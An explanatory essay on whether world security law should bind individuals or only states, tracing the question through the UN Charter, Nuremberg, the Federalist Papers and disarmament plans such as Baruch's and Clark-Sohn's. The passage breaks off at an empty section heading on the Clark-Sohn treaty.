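# Whether world security law should bind individuals directly or only states

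## What it means for a law to bind a person or a state

World security law means rules, intended to apply everywhere, that forbid war or the making of weapons or technologies that could cause mass harm. Some of these rules already exist. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids member states from using force against one another, and several treaties ban particular weapons. Many others are only proposals, which philosophers, lawyers and scientists have been drafting since at least the eighteenth century.

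Anyone who drafts a world security law has to choose its addressee, the party that must obey it and is liable for breaking it. Some drafters address only governments. Others address the individuals who would start the war or build the weapon, whatever their own government thinks of it. A third group addresses governments but requires each of them to forbid and punish the conduct at home. The choice affects whether anyone can enforce the law without a war, and how much power an outside authority has within a country. The same choice arises for bans on dangerous AI and for the idea of an AI guardian, a hypothetical advanced AI with the limited task of preventing war or other catastrophes.

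World government is a much larger idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as all humankind under one common political authority. The entry also gives international lawyer Richard Falk's list of minimum requirements: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. A ban on one class of weapon requires neither a general legislature nor a world leader. People who used the term "world government" often meant something more limited. Albert Einstein, for example, called for one in 1946 to settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and to hold all the offensive weapons.

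How much a law covers is a separate matter from whom it binds. World federalists want a world authority with limited powers, which would make few laws but apply them to individuals. According to the legal scholar Ranney (2012), in *World Peace Through Law*, they mean law "enforceable upon individuals", made by a global legislature and applied by global courts and police. Ranney prefers a middle course of arms reductions, compulsory settlement of disputes between nations, and an international peace force, but no global legislature.

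### How international law ordinarily works

Much of international law consists of treaties, which are written agreements that bind the governments that join them. A country's internal affairs are normally left to its own government. As Partan explained in *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law* (1965), the state with jurisdiction (legal authority) over individuals is responsible for making them comply with a treaty.

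The Charter follows this pattern. It rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so no state is another's legal superior. Its ban on force covers what members do in their international relations. Another clause keeps the organisation out of matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement measures by the Security Council. The Council, made up of fifteen states, can declare a threat to the peace and order a response, and all members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The response can range from cutting trade, transport and communications to military action. But the Charter gives the Council no police force or standing army, so it relies on member governments to cut trade and supply troops. They supply the troops under agreements that each government must first negotiate and ratify.

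China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Security Council. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. It has no such rule for votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can block enforcement against itself.

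The veto also stops weapons oversight. In September 2026 China and Russia vetoed an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, and the General Assembly took up the case two weeks later (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Eleven members had voted for the draft and two had abstained (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 30 October both voting rules defeated drafts in the same meeting. Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, and a rival Russian draft then fell short of the nine votes it needed, with three in favour, one against and eleven abstaining (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026).

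Vetoes regularly block Security Council proposals. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 265 proposals blocked by April 2026. Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counts seven drafts vetoed in 2024, the most since 1986.

Partan wrote that individuals used to enter international law only in marginal cases, when they were accused of piracy or of assaulting an ambassador. The trial of German leaders at Nuremberg after the Second World War changed that. The *Formulation of the Nurnberg Principles*, written in 1950 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, summarises the rules that the tribunal applied. It starts from the principle that international law can put duties on a person directly, rather than through national law. A defendant cannot plead that national law allowed the act or that he was head of state. Nor can he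 plead superior orders, provided "a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

The list, though, has only three kinds of crime: crimes against peace (chiefly planning or waging aggressive war), war crimes, and crimes against humanity. The Commission meant the charge of waging aggressive war to apply only to high-ranking officers and officials, not to everyone in uniform. Building a forbidden weapon is not listed as a separate crime.

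### Four questions that people run together

"Binding individuals" can refer to whom the law commands, who suffers the consequences of a breach, who enforces the law, or who is monitored. The same law can bind individuals in some of these senses and states in others.

In 1962 the United States proposed an outline for a disarmament treaty under which each government would pass laws imposing duties on the people and organisations under its jurisdiction. The treaty itself would have commanded only governments. A physicist in Chicago would have had a legal duty not to build bombs, but under American law rather than the treaty.

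A sanction is a penalty for breaking a law, and it can fall on someone other than the party the law binds. When a government breaks a law, economic sanctions cut its country's trade, and the loss falls on firms and households that may have had no part in the breach. Punishing officials can also enforce a law that binds their state. Partan discusses a 1964 report for the American arms control agency in which Roger Fisher of Harvard Law School advised against punishing officials for breaching an arms limit as such, partly because the limits are often ambiguous. In Fisher's scheme, the arms limit binds the state, and officials are punished only if they refuse to carry out a later ruling that their conduct broke the treaty.

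Whom a law binds and who enforces it need to be specified separately, because a law can bind individuals and still depend on governments to catch them. At Nuremberg, the law bound the defendants personally, but the victorious governments had captured them and set up the court.

Whom a law binds is a separate question from whom it monitors, though the two are easily confused. A treaty that binds only governments may still provide for inspections of private factories. A law can also bind every person without the police watching everyone, as laws against murder do. A law that makes every person liable for building a weapon may require little monitoring of individuals if the weapon depends on a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or site that a violator needs and an inspector can watch.

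### Three designs

In the states-only design, the law binds governments, and the state is responsible for any breach. The UN Charter's ban on force works this way. Each government decides how to make its own soldiers, firms and scientists comply. If a state breaches the law, other states can respond with measures such as protest, economic sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

Direct liability means that a person answers for a breach to an authority above national governments, whatever their own government says. Nuremberg is the precedent, and the Clark-Sohn plan extends the idea to disarmament. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, first published the plan in 1958 as a draft revision of the UN Charter that would provide for complete disarmament and enforceable law. In a treaty version that Partan summarises, a General Conference would define which acts or omissions by individuals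 and private organisations count as violations. A UN civil police force would investigate and make arrests, and an Attorney-General of the United Nations would prosecute the accused before UN regional courts.

Under national implementation, a treaty binds states and requires each one to forbid and punish the conduct under its own criminal law, in addition to achieving the result that a states-only treaty would require. Both superpowers proposed this in their disarmament plans of the early 1960s. The Soviet draft required each party to make any attempt by individuals or organisations to reconstitute nuclear weapons a criminal offence. The American outline called for "appropriate penalties", which each country would set. Neither plan included an international criminal court.

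Partan noticed that the drafts left open whether a treaty should define the offence itself, so that every country enforces the same rule, or let each government judge what legislation it needs. Letting governments decide makes the treaty easier for them to accept, but gives the other side less reason to believe that they are keeping the agreement.

### Forty people in a laboratory

Suppose a world ban on some weapon is in force, and forty people are building the weapon in a hidden laboratory. Their government may be running the laboratory, may know about it and tolerate it, or may not know it exists. The three designs determine only what happens after someone finds the laboratory.

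| | The government runs it | The government tolerates it | The government does not know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **States only** | The state has broken the law. Other states put pressure on it, up to sanctions or force. The forty answer to no outside authority. | Other states press the government to close the laboratory and treat a refusal as the state's breach. | Other states inform the government, which deals with the forty as it sees fit. |
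| **Direct liability** | A world prosecutor charges the forty, along with the officials who gave the orders. Their government's approval is no defence. | The prosecutor charges the forty, and any official whose help amounts to complicity. | The prosecutor charges the forty. The government has done nothing wrong, and its police may help with the arrests. |
| **National implementation** | The treaty obliges the government to prosecute its own staff. If it does not, the state is in breach, and other states have to take that up with the government. | The country already has a law against the laboratory, and the treaty obliges the government to apply it. | The country's own police and courts deal with the forty under national law. |

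Much depends on how the law is drafted, especially in the states-only row. A treaty containing only the rule "no state shall make this weapon" does not obviously cover forty private citizens. To cover them, it has to make each state answerable for what happens on its territory.

The distinction between these cases comes from the disarmament literature. In 1958, the legal scholar Louis Henkin distinguished a person who breaks an arms agreement "for private purposes contrary to the wishes of his government" from one who acts in collusion with the authorities. Partan thought this left out a middle ground, which he called "partially authorized semi-official conduct". He also objected to treating a government as having a single will. A defence ministry might shelter a laboratory that violates the treaty while the legislature and most of the public want the treaty kept, and "tolerated by the government"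 would describe that situation only roughly.

### Combinations, confederations and federations

A drafter can combine different ways of binding states and individuals. The Nuremberg judgment recognized duties on individuals "as well as upon States". Clark and Sohn's General Conference would have made both regulations binding on member states and rules that individuals would be personally liable for breaking. Under another treaty, national courts could handle cases about laboratories the government did not know about, while a world court handled cases about the government's own laboratories.

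A single treaty can bind both a state and its people. A later tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the argument that international obligations apply only to states (the Mazal Library reproduces the judgment). "Nations can act only through human beings", the judges wrote, and they held that when Germany ratified the Hague and Geneva Conventions, it bound each of its subjects to observe them.

Political theory draws the same distinction between confederations and federations. In a confederation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003), the centre's decisions typically bind the member units but not their citizens directly. Members can usually leave and can veto many decisions, and the centre has no tax base of its own. In a federation, the central and member governments both act directly on citizens, under a constitution that neither level can change alone. By these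 criteria, the United Nations looks much more like a confederation. The entry classes the European Union as a confederation with several federal elements. One of these existed by the 1960s, when, as Partan noted, private persons and firms could already sue the European Communities' executive authorities in the Communities' own court.

The standard example of a confederation is the American union before its present Constitution. Its Congress sent the state governments requisitions, demands for money or troops that it could not enforce. In 1787 Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist No. 16* that a workable union had to carry its authority "to the persons of the citizens". The two systems overlapped, however, as James Madison pointed out in *Federalist No. 40*. The new government would in some instances act on the states as collective bodies, and the old Confederation already acted directly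 on individuals in matters such as piracy, the post office and courts-martial.

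## The case for binding individuals: the argument of the Federalist Papers

The Federalist Papers are 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to urge New Yorkers to ratify the new American Constitution. The Constitution would replace the Articles of Confederation, under which Congress depended on requisitions, its demands to the thirteen states for money and troops. Hamilton thought the fault was that Congress commanded states rather than individuals, and his argument became the standard case for making world law bind individuals.

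The core of it comes from Publius, in *The Federalist 15* (1787), an essay that Hamilton wrote and then extended in later numbers. In outline:

1. A law needs a sanction. Without a penalty for disobedience, a command is only advice.
2. A penalty can work in two ways, through courts and their officers or through military force.
3. Courts can act only on people. A judge can pronounce sentence on a government, but nobody can jail a government, and in the last resort only an army can carry out the sentence.
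4. Governments will often disobey a union that commands them.
5. A union that makes law for governments must therefore either fight its members or let them ignore it.
6. A union that wants obedience without war has to make law for individuals.

Hamilton saw nothing absurd in a treaty between independent nations for defined purposes, provided that it settled every detail in advance and left nothing to later discretion. He wrote that such treaties existed but depended on the parties' good faith. He expected little from them, since the European powers had formed triple and quadruple alliances early in the eighteenth century and broken them almost at once. His main target was a union that claims continuing authority over its members and keeps making new demands of them. A treaty that bans one weapon in fixed terms is the kind of agreement he thought possible but unreliable. An international agency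 that could issue new orders to governments as technology changed would look more like the Congress he was attacking.

### Why governments disobey

Some Americans had expected the states to comply out of common interest. Hamilton replied that people behave worse in groups than alone, because members of a group share the disgrace of a bad act and each feels less of it, and because faction can push an assembly into things its members would blush to do in private life. He offered no evidence for this beyond the agreement of "all accurate observers". If it is true, it applies to a federal congress or a world assembly as much as to a state legislature.

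His other reasons depend less on psychology. People who hold power dislike outside control. And if a federal measure needs a state legislature to carry it out, the legislators will ask whether it suits their own state, often without knowing the national reasons for it. Under the Articles, thirteen state governments judged every important measure this way. *Constitutionalism and Publius' Critique of Popular Government* (Silver, 2024) connects the criticism of confederacies with the Roman maxim that nobody should judge their own case.

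When one state defaults, it also gives the others an excuse to do the same. Hamilton imagined legislators asking why they should bear more than their share of a common burden, and he thought even far-sighted people found that hard to answer. Oliver Ellsworth, defending the Constitution at Connecticut's ratifying convention on 4 January 1788, said that some states had paid nothing after the war, and that others had paid at first but stopped when they saw that they were carrying the rest. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who went further and thought that every state had used the mere likelihood of default elsewhere as its pretext.

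Economists would call this free-riding, and it does not require the legislators to be shameless. A state that paid its quota bore the whole cost of the payment but shared the benefit with twelve others. Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal Cost Sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, used a simple public goods model to show that rational states would not have shared costs as the Articles intended.

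### Why force against a state means war

A union could try to solve the problem by giving itself the right to use force against its member states. In No. 16 Hamilton expected this to fail because several states would usually be in default at once and would unite to defend themselves. A large state could also win over its neighbours by warning of a danger to everyone's liberty, or bring in a foreign power. He thought the first such war would probably end the union.

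Hamilton thought the Confederation was more likely to end quietly. The states that had paid would not want to fight the ones that had not, and would find it easier to stop paying too. Congress would also struggle to say when force was justified, because a state could always claim that it was unable to pay, and outsiders could seldom prove that it was merely unwilling. Whichever faction controlled Congress could exploit that doubt against its rivals. Hamilton also did not see where the army would come from, since Congress raised troops by requisition and would have depended on the states to supply the soldiers needed to coerce them.

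Madison took several years to accept this, according to *The International Law Origins of American Federalism* (Bellia and Clark, 2020). In 1781 he was the main author of a report asking for an express power to use force against disobedient states, by marching troops inside their borders or stationing armed ships outside their harbours. Congress never acted on it. In April 1787 he still wanted that power, though he admitted to George Washington that using force on a whole state would be difficult and awkward. The Virginia Plan, which he helped to prepare for the Constitutional Convention that May, would have let the national legislature call out "the force of the Union" against a member that failed in its duty.

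George Mason of Virginia objected on 30 May that nobody could punish a state collectively. He wanted a government that acted on individuals and punished only the guilty. The next day Madison told the Convention that the more he thought about using force on a people collectively, the more he doubted that it was practicable, just or effective. He said a state under attack would treat the force as a declaration of war and would probably consider the union dissolved. He moved to postpone the clause on force, which came from his own plan.

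William Paterson revived the idea in June with the New Jersey Plan, which kept the power to command states and added military coercion. Randolph called coercion "impracticable, expensive, cruel to individuals". Madison warned the small states, which liked the plan best, that the coercion could fall only on them because the large states would be too strong to attack. The Convention rejected the plan.

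In a second Connecticut speech, on 7 January 1788, Ellsworth said the choice was between "a coercion of law" and "a coercion of arms". He argued that an army sent against a state brings the same calamity on the innocent and the guilty, whereas a court singles out the person who broke the law. This argument rests on fairness, so it would hold even if the union could easily win every such war. It also counts against economic sanctions, which harm the innocent along with the guilty.

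### Doing nothing and openly resisting

In No. 16, Hamilton raised the obvious objection that a state hostile to the union can also obstruct laws that bind individuals, and the union then has to fight it anyway. Much of the argument depends on his reply.

If a federal measure needs a state law before it takes effect, the state can defeat it by doing nothing or by passing a law with no substance. Because nobody can point to a clear act of disobedience, the public is not alarmed, and the state's leaders may even take credit for the evasion. If the federal law applies directly to citizens, the state cannot defeat it by doing nothing. Its leaders have to obstruct the law openly, and everyone can see that they have broken the constitution. Hamilton thought they would seldom dare, because they would need the support of the courts and most of the people as well as the legislature.

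If Congress requisitions money from Rhode Island, the state assembly can withhold it by failing to act. If Congress instead puts a duty on imported rum, a federal officer in Providence collects it from the merchant, who must pay or go before a judge. The assembly can then protect the merchant only by ordering someone to obstruct the officer.

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 27* (1787), gave more reasons to expect little trouble for the collector. The federal government could use each state's ordinary magistrates, and every state officer would swear to uphold the Constitution. Citizens who met federal authority in daily life would get used to it and come to respect it. A faction that might hope to beat its own state government would hardly expect to beat the combined strength of the union.

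Legal scholars still disagree about how much help Hamilton expected from the states. Wesley Campbell reads No. 27 as evidence that Congress could order state officers to carry out federal law. Bellia and Clark reply that it shows only that those officers must respect valid federal law in their normal duties. Modern Supreme Court rulings forbid Congress to commandeer the states. On both readings of No. 27, the peaceful enforcement Hamilton promised depended on local judges and officials who accepted federal law as binding.

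Hamilton conceded that the design might not always keep the peace. At the end of No. 16 he wrote that no form of government can always prevent or control a feud that spreads through a whole nation or a large part of it. Ellsworth likewise conceded that the states and the union can fight if they want to.

### What the requisitions brought in

Hamilton predicted that a union which commands governments will either go to war with them or be ignored. The American record bears on the second possibility, because Congress could not penalize the states. Hamilton complained in *The Federalist 21* (1787) that Congress could not fine a state or suspend its privileges, and that the Articles gave it no express power to use force.

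In 1786 the Board of Treasury, which handled Congress's finances, sent the states a statement of account, which Documenting the American South reproduces. Congress had called for $11,977,062 since September 1782, and by the end of June 1786 the states had paid 29 percent of it and still owed $8,523,252. But the total appears to include $3,777,062 that Congress requested only in August 1786, in a resolution also in Documenting the American South. Without that sum, the states had paid about 42 percent. Roughly a fifth of what they paid was in certificates for interest on the domestic debt rather than in coin. In the two and a half years up to June 1786, the coin they sent exceeded the cost of running the civil government by only $39,032, and payments on the foreign debt had to come out of that.

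Compliance had been somewhat better during the war. Financial History (2017) puts it at roughly half in 1781 and 1782. Congress then collected almost nothing from the August 1786 requisition, although accounts of the amount differ. Calvin Johnson (2005), in *The Rise of the Righteous Anger*, says it collected $663, while Financial History (2015) gives 2 percent, which would be about $75,000. New Jersey refused outright, arguing that its people already paid enough through the import duties of New York and Philadelphia.

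Hamilton exaggerated when he called the requisitions mere recommendations, because for several years the states met between two fifths and a half of them even though nobody could enforce payment. The trend fits his account of how default spreads, but it also fits other explanations, and historians disagree about how much each one contributed.

One explanation is that the states acted in their own interests. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) tested two views against data on troop requisitions. Federalists held that states contributed when the army was protecting their own interests, while Anti-Federalists held that states contributed out of duty to the union. With one important caveat, the data fit the Federalist view better.

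Another explanation is that the states could not raise the money. Gold and silver coin was scarce, and the states relied on property and poll taxes that became more burdensome as the war went on. According to the bookseller Woodslane, Roger Brown's *Redeeming the Republic* shows that state governments repeatedly tried to crack down on unpaid taxes and retreated when the public resisted. The Treasury Board blamed the states' tax laws for mixing state and federal taxes and for relying too heavily on direct taxes and on the diligence of the collectors.

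Some of the missing money also went to the union's creditors through the states. As Financial History (2015) explains, Pennsylvania and other states exchanged their own citizens' federal securities for state bonds, then deducted what Congress owed on those securities from their requisitions. By 1786 the states had taken over much of the national debt.

Some people disputed the Federalists' diagnosis at the time, and others have disputed it since. A historian's essay at History Cooperative notes that many citizens of the 1780s disagreed with the famous men at the Convention and left a rich record of their ideas. Economists argue in *The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* that Congress's difficulty in getting money from the states was a benefit of the system.

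The cause matters, because binding individuals gets around an unwilling legislature but doesn't help a federal collector get money from a farmer with no coin. In No. 21, Hamilton wanted the union both to tax people directly and to rely mainly on duties on goods, which people pay in small amounts and can partly avoid by buying less. If federal revenue improved afterwards, the new kind of tax may have been part of the reason.

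### What happened in leagues that used force

The Federalists also predicted that coercing governments would lead to war, and for evidence they used the history of older confederacies. Madison had compiled notes on these confederacies by about May 1787, according to *Partly National, Partly Federal* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2021), and he drew on those notes for the essays.

In *The Federalist 18* (1787), Madison and Hamilton describe the Amphictyonic Council, a league of Greek cities that could fine a member and use the league's full force against it. When the Phocians ploughed land sacred to Apollo, the council fined them, but Athens and Sparta encouraged them not to pay. Thebes and other cities took up arms to enforce the fine. They were the weaker side, so they invited in Philip of Macedon, who took control of the league. The episode illustrates almost every danger Hamilton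 listed, including the involvement of a foreign ally.

In the United Netherlands, seven provinces owed quotas to a common treasury. Madison and Hamilton report in *The Federalist 20* (1787) that troops had more than once collected the arrears "at the point of bayonet". They called this "practicable, though dreadful" in a union where one member, as Holland was, is stronger than all the rest and several others are too small to resist. They thought it utterly impracticable in a union where several members are equally strong and each could hold out alone.

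Ellsworth and Johnson instead used this history to show Connecticut that every serious league had some power of coercion, so they cited cases in which coercion had worked. When the Boeotians refused to pay a fine, the Amphictyonic Council confiscated their territory, and they came to terms. The German empire had about three hundred principalities and republics in ten districts, each with an officer who used troops to carry out the empire's decrees. Both men still thought force was a bad method, and Johnson said it led directly to civil war. But their examples make it hard to claim that coercing a member always breaks up the league.

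The Swiss confederation was a problem for all of them because it was loose and had lasted. Ellsworth explained that the cantons were small, poor and protected by the Alps, and that France had a treaty right to force a settlement on any canton that refused one. The Achaean league, which Madison admired as a much closer union than the Amphictyonic one, still fell to Rome, and he regretted how little anyone knew about how it had worked. A handful of leagues, chosen by men who were arguing for a particular constitution, cannot establish a general law. They do support the narrower claim in No. 20 that force against members depends on a large imbalance of strength.

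### When a threat is credible

The argument rests on a more general principle, that any enforcer's threat of any penalty is credible only if the enforcer would be better off carrying it out than letting the breach stand.

Let L be the enforcer's loss if the breach stands, including losses from later breaches by others who copy it. Let C be the enforcer's loss from imposing the penalty, and p the probability that the penalty ends the breach. An enforcer who does nothing loses L. One who acts loses C, and also loses L if the penalty fails, so the expected loss is C + (1 − p)L. Acting leads to a smaller expected loss only when C is less than p × L.

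Suppose a merchant evades $1,000 in duty, and that if he gets away with it, other merchants will copy him and the government will lose $10,000 in total. Arresting and trying him costs $500 and works nine times in ten. The expected cost of arresting him is $500 plus a tenth of $10,000, or $1,500, compared with $10,000 for doing nothing, so the merchant should expect to be arrested.

Now suppose a state withholds $300,000, and imitation by other states would bring the loss to $1.5 million. A military campaign against the state costs $5 million in money and damage and succeeds six times in ten. The expected cost of acting is $5 million plus four tenths of $1.5 million, or $5.6 million, while doing nothing costs $1.5 million. The state's leaders can make the same calculation, so the threat does not deter them. With these invented figures, the threat would be credible only if the breach cost more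 than about $8.3 million.

Hamilton was writing about taxes, where the loss from a single default is small compared with a war. A world security law may deal with breaches that could kill millions of people, which would make L enormous. Threatening war over an unpaid quota was never credible, but threatening it over a secret weapons programme can be, at least against a weak country, though C is also enormous if the country has nuclear weapons.

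The condition also shows that an enforcer has options besides courts and arms. It can look for a penalty less harmful than war, and Hamilton himself mentioned fines and the loss of privileges in No. 21. In 1786 Congress considered a proposal to charge states 10 percent a year on late payments, according to the Tax Foundation. A fine alone achieves little, because a government that will not pay its quota is unlikely to pay the surcharge. But a union can withhold something a member wants without the member's cooperation. Rhode Island sent nobody to the Convention, and Bellia and Clark note that it ratified the Constitution only after Congress threatened it with trade sanctions. The new federal government had put effective pressure on a state without using a court or an army. However, Rhode Island was small and surrounded by the union it was refusing to join, so its case is weak evidence of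 how such pressure would work on a great power.

### Which premises hold outside America

Some of the argument applies in any place or period. No court can imprison a government, collective punishment hurts innocent people, and governments that share the cost of something that benefits them all do copy each other's failures to pay. Hamilton's claim that a command without a penalty is only advice is partly a definition, and the requisition figures show that governments sometimes follow such advice. His opponents, the Anti-Federalists, disputed more of the argument.

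The claim that a union can reach individuals peacefully depends much more on American conditions. Hamilton could assume a single supreme law that state judges swore to uphold, and citizens who would side with the union if their own legislature defied it. He could also assume that no state was a match for all the others together, although the Whiskey Rebellion, the nullification crisis and the Civil War later tested even that assumption. A world authority would begin with none of these advantages. Its largest members would have their own armies, and several would be strong enough to hold out alone. Madison and Hamilton thought force could not work in that situation.

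The argument also has a logical gap. It shows that commanding governments works poorly, and Hamilton concluded from this that the law should command individuals. That follows only if governments will not shield those individuals, or will find it hard to do so. He filled the gap with his distinction between doing nothing and openly resisting, but that distinction works only where the central authority has its own officers on the spot, or local officers who will act for it.

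In 1790 a federal marshal could arrest a smuggler in Boston without asking the government of Massachusetts for permission or help. Suppose instead that a world prosecutor has a warrant for the forty people in the hidden laboratory but no police in their country, and so must ask their government to hand them over. The government can protect them by doing nothing, much as a state assembly could once ignore a demand from Congress for money. The law binds the forty personally, but the request for their arrest is still a requisition. To gain the advantage that Hamilton described, a world authority would need courts and officers inside each country, and local judges and police who accepted their orders as law.

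## How plans for world law made individuals liable

In 1939 the American journalist Clarence Streit applied Hamilton's argument to the League of Nations, which he had covered from Geneva for the *New York Times*. The League gave instructions to governments, and Japan, Italy and Germany had defied it. In *Union Now* Streit proposed that fifteen democracies, including the United States, Britain and France, form a federal union with common citizenship, defence, currency, trade and communications. He drew openly on the Federalist Papers for his contrast between a league of governments and a union of citizens.

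Citizens of Streit's proposed union would have been liable in its courts for breaking its laws. Streit followed the American model, in which the central government has its own officers to make arrests. But these laws would have bound individuals only in countries that were unlikely to fight one another. Nobody in Germany or Japan, the likely aggressors, would have been liable, and those states would have faced an ordinary military threat instead. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, the historian Baratta describes Streit's aim as uniting the democracies so that their greater strength would overawe the fascist states and prevent the war.

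Hans Kelsen, an Austrian-born jurist then teaching at Berkeley, argued for individual liability on different grounds. In *Peace Through Law* (1944) he compared international law with the law of early societies, in which a victim's family could take revenge on any relative of the killer. Domestic legal systems had gradually replaced this collective liability with punishment of the person at fault. International law had not, and reprisals and wars still punished whole populations. Mason and Ellsworth had made the same complaint about sending an army against a state, but Kelsen treated collective liability as an early stage of law that nations could expect to outgrow.

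Kelsen proposed that an international court try members of governments who started or provoked a war in breach of international law, and people who committed war crimes. He thought a world federal state was too remote to plan for, and he believed that courts had historically come long before central governments with police. So he began with a court that could decide disputes between states without asking their consent each time, and left the member states to carry out its judgments. Arrests therefore depended on the defendant's own government, or on whoever had defeated it. The forty people in the hidden laboratory would probably not have faced trial, since building a weapon is not the same as starting a war.

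In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves argued that wars break out wherever sovereign groups meet with no law above them, and that tribes, feudal lords and city-states stopped fighting one another only when they came under a common law. In his view, armed action against a whole nation is war even if a league authorises it, and police can enforce only a law that applies to individuals. Hamilton had drawn a similar conclusion from the failure of the requisitions, but Reves based his on a general theory of war. He did not draft a list of crimes or plans for a court or police force. In October 1945 Albert Einstein, Thomas Mann and others published an open letter that recommended the book and likened the new United Nations Charter to the Articles of Confederation.

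### The Baruch Plan and its missing court

The American proposals for controlling atomic energy brought the idea of punishing individuals into official diplomacy. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented them to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that the United Nations could "prescribe individual responsibility and punishment" on the principles that the four Allied powers were then applying at Nuremberg.

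He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and license the rest. Its treaty would fix penalties for five offences:

- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or that it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
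- creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms

The forty people would have committed at least the last of these as soon as they started work. This would also have been fairly easy to prove, because only the Authority could lawfully do such work. Baruch said that any visible operation by anyone else would be an unambiguous danger signal.

Baruch did not say who would arrest or try the forty, and his speech mentioned no court, prosecutor or police. He also left unclear whether the offender in his five offences was a person or a country. In his example of seizing a plant, the offender was a "malevolent nation" that could then make a bomb within twelve months. He proposed that penalties be as severe as the nations wished, and as immediate and certain as possible.

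Baruch said the question of punishment led straight to the veto in the Security Council. He wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but he proposed no change to it on other subjects. An independent criminal court with its own marshals would not need a Council vote for each case, so his concern with the veto suggests that he expected the great powers to do the punishing and had states in mind at least as much as persons. Abolishing the veto on atomic energy would have removed a legal obstacle to penalties against the Soviet Union, but it would not have made them any easier to impose in practice.

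The Soviet government would not give up its veto. It also wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations, whereas the United States wanted an agreement before it reduced its stockpile. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the six months after the speech. The Soviet Union abstained when the proposal came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

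### The Chicago draft

A committee of eleven scholars and writers had meanwhile been drafting a world constitution. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) proposed a Federal Republic of the World with power to tax, issue money, regulate commerce and supervise migration, as well as to keep the peace. Its laws on peace would be "binding upon communities and upon individuals as well". The draft does not argue from the Federalist Papers, but it recognisably follows the American model, including a clause that reserves undelegated powers to the member states.

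The Chamber of Guardians would set a ceiling for each country's militia, and only the world government could maintain forces or manufacture arms above that ceiling. A laboratory that built a forbidden weapon would break this rule, but the draft does not itself make building one a crime. The republic's legislature, the Council, would have to pass a law defining the offence and setting the penalty.

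The forty could then expect a trial in a federal court. The draft provides for lower federal courts, an appeal court in each of nine world regions, and a Grand Tribunal of sixty justices in five benches. One bench hears cases between the world government and individual citizens. The draft forbids arbitrary search or seizure, unfair trials, excessive penalties and retroactive laws, and it rules out the death penalty under federal law. In an emergency the authorities could suspend freedom of speech and assembly, but not the guarantees about searches and trials. An elected Tribune of the People would defend individuals against the world government and the member states.

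The draft assigns no one to arrest the forty. It creates a world army under the Guardians but no civil police, so the arrests would have to be made by national police acting for the republic, by soldiers, or by a force the Council set up by law. The separation of powers is also weaker than in the American Constitution, because one person would be head of the executive, chief justice of the Grand Tribunal and chairman of the Guardians. If soldiers made the arrests, the person in charge of them would also preside over the highest court and hold the power to pardon.

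World federation had some political support in these years. *The Politics of World Federation* records hearings on it in the American Congress between 1948 and 1950. United World Federalists, the main American campaign group, asked for a government with direct jurisdiction over individuals, but only in matters that nations put under its authority. Clark and Sohn worked out in detail what this more limited government would require.

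### The Clark-Sohn plan

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn produced two legal schemes. They published the first, a proposed revision of the United Nations Charter, as *World Peace Through World Law* in 1958, with a second edition in 1960. The second, a later draft treaty, would create a World Disarmament and World Development Organization within the framework of the United Nations and leave the existing Charter in place. The third edition of *World Peace Through World Law* (Clark and Sohn, 1966) is subtitled "Two Alternative Plans".

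The Charter revision was the more radical. As Baratta summarises it, the peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, whose members would vote as individuals, not on their governments' instructions. The Assembly would make law on disarmament and peace. An Executive Council answerable to it would replace the Security Council, and the veto would disappear. Every country would give up its armed forces over ten years, leaving only a World Peace Force with military weapons. World courts could try anyone who broke the law, including a head of government.

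Clark and Sohn also wanted to protect people from the United Nations. An annex to the revised Charter contained a bill of rights that guaranteed the accused a fair trial and prohibited retroactive laws, second trials for the same offence and unreasonable searches. It also banned the death penalty, excessive fines and cruel or unusual punishments. The Assembly would set the penalty for each offence within those limits, which in practice left fines and imprisonment.

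As Partan summarises the draft treaty, articles 7 and 8 let the General Conference define acts and omissions as personal offences, and article 66 provided for the Attorney-General, regional courts and civil police to deal with them. The Conference's regulations for member states could cover disarmament, nuclear energy and the use of outer space.

Under these articles, Clark and Sohn's Conference could punish omissions, so it could make it a crime to keep inspectors out or withhold records, as well as to build a weapon. It could also keep adding offences, and so respond to a new weapon without another round of ratification by every government. Baruch's five offences, by contrast, would have been written into the treaty itself. The Conference would have been a world legislature with a narrow subject, and a government that joined could not have known in advance every offence for which its citizens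 might be imprisoned.

### The laboratory under the Clark-Sohn treaty

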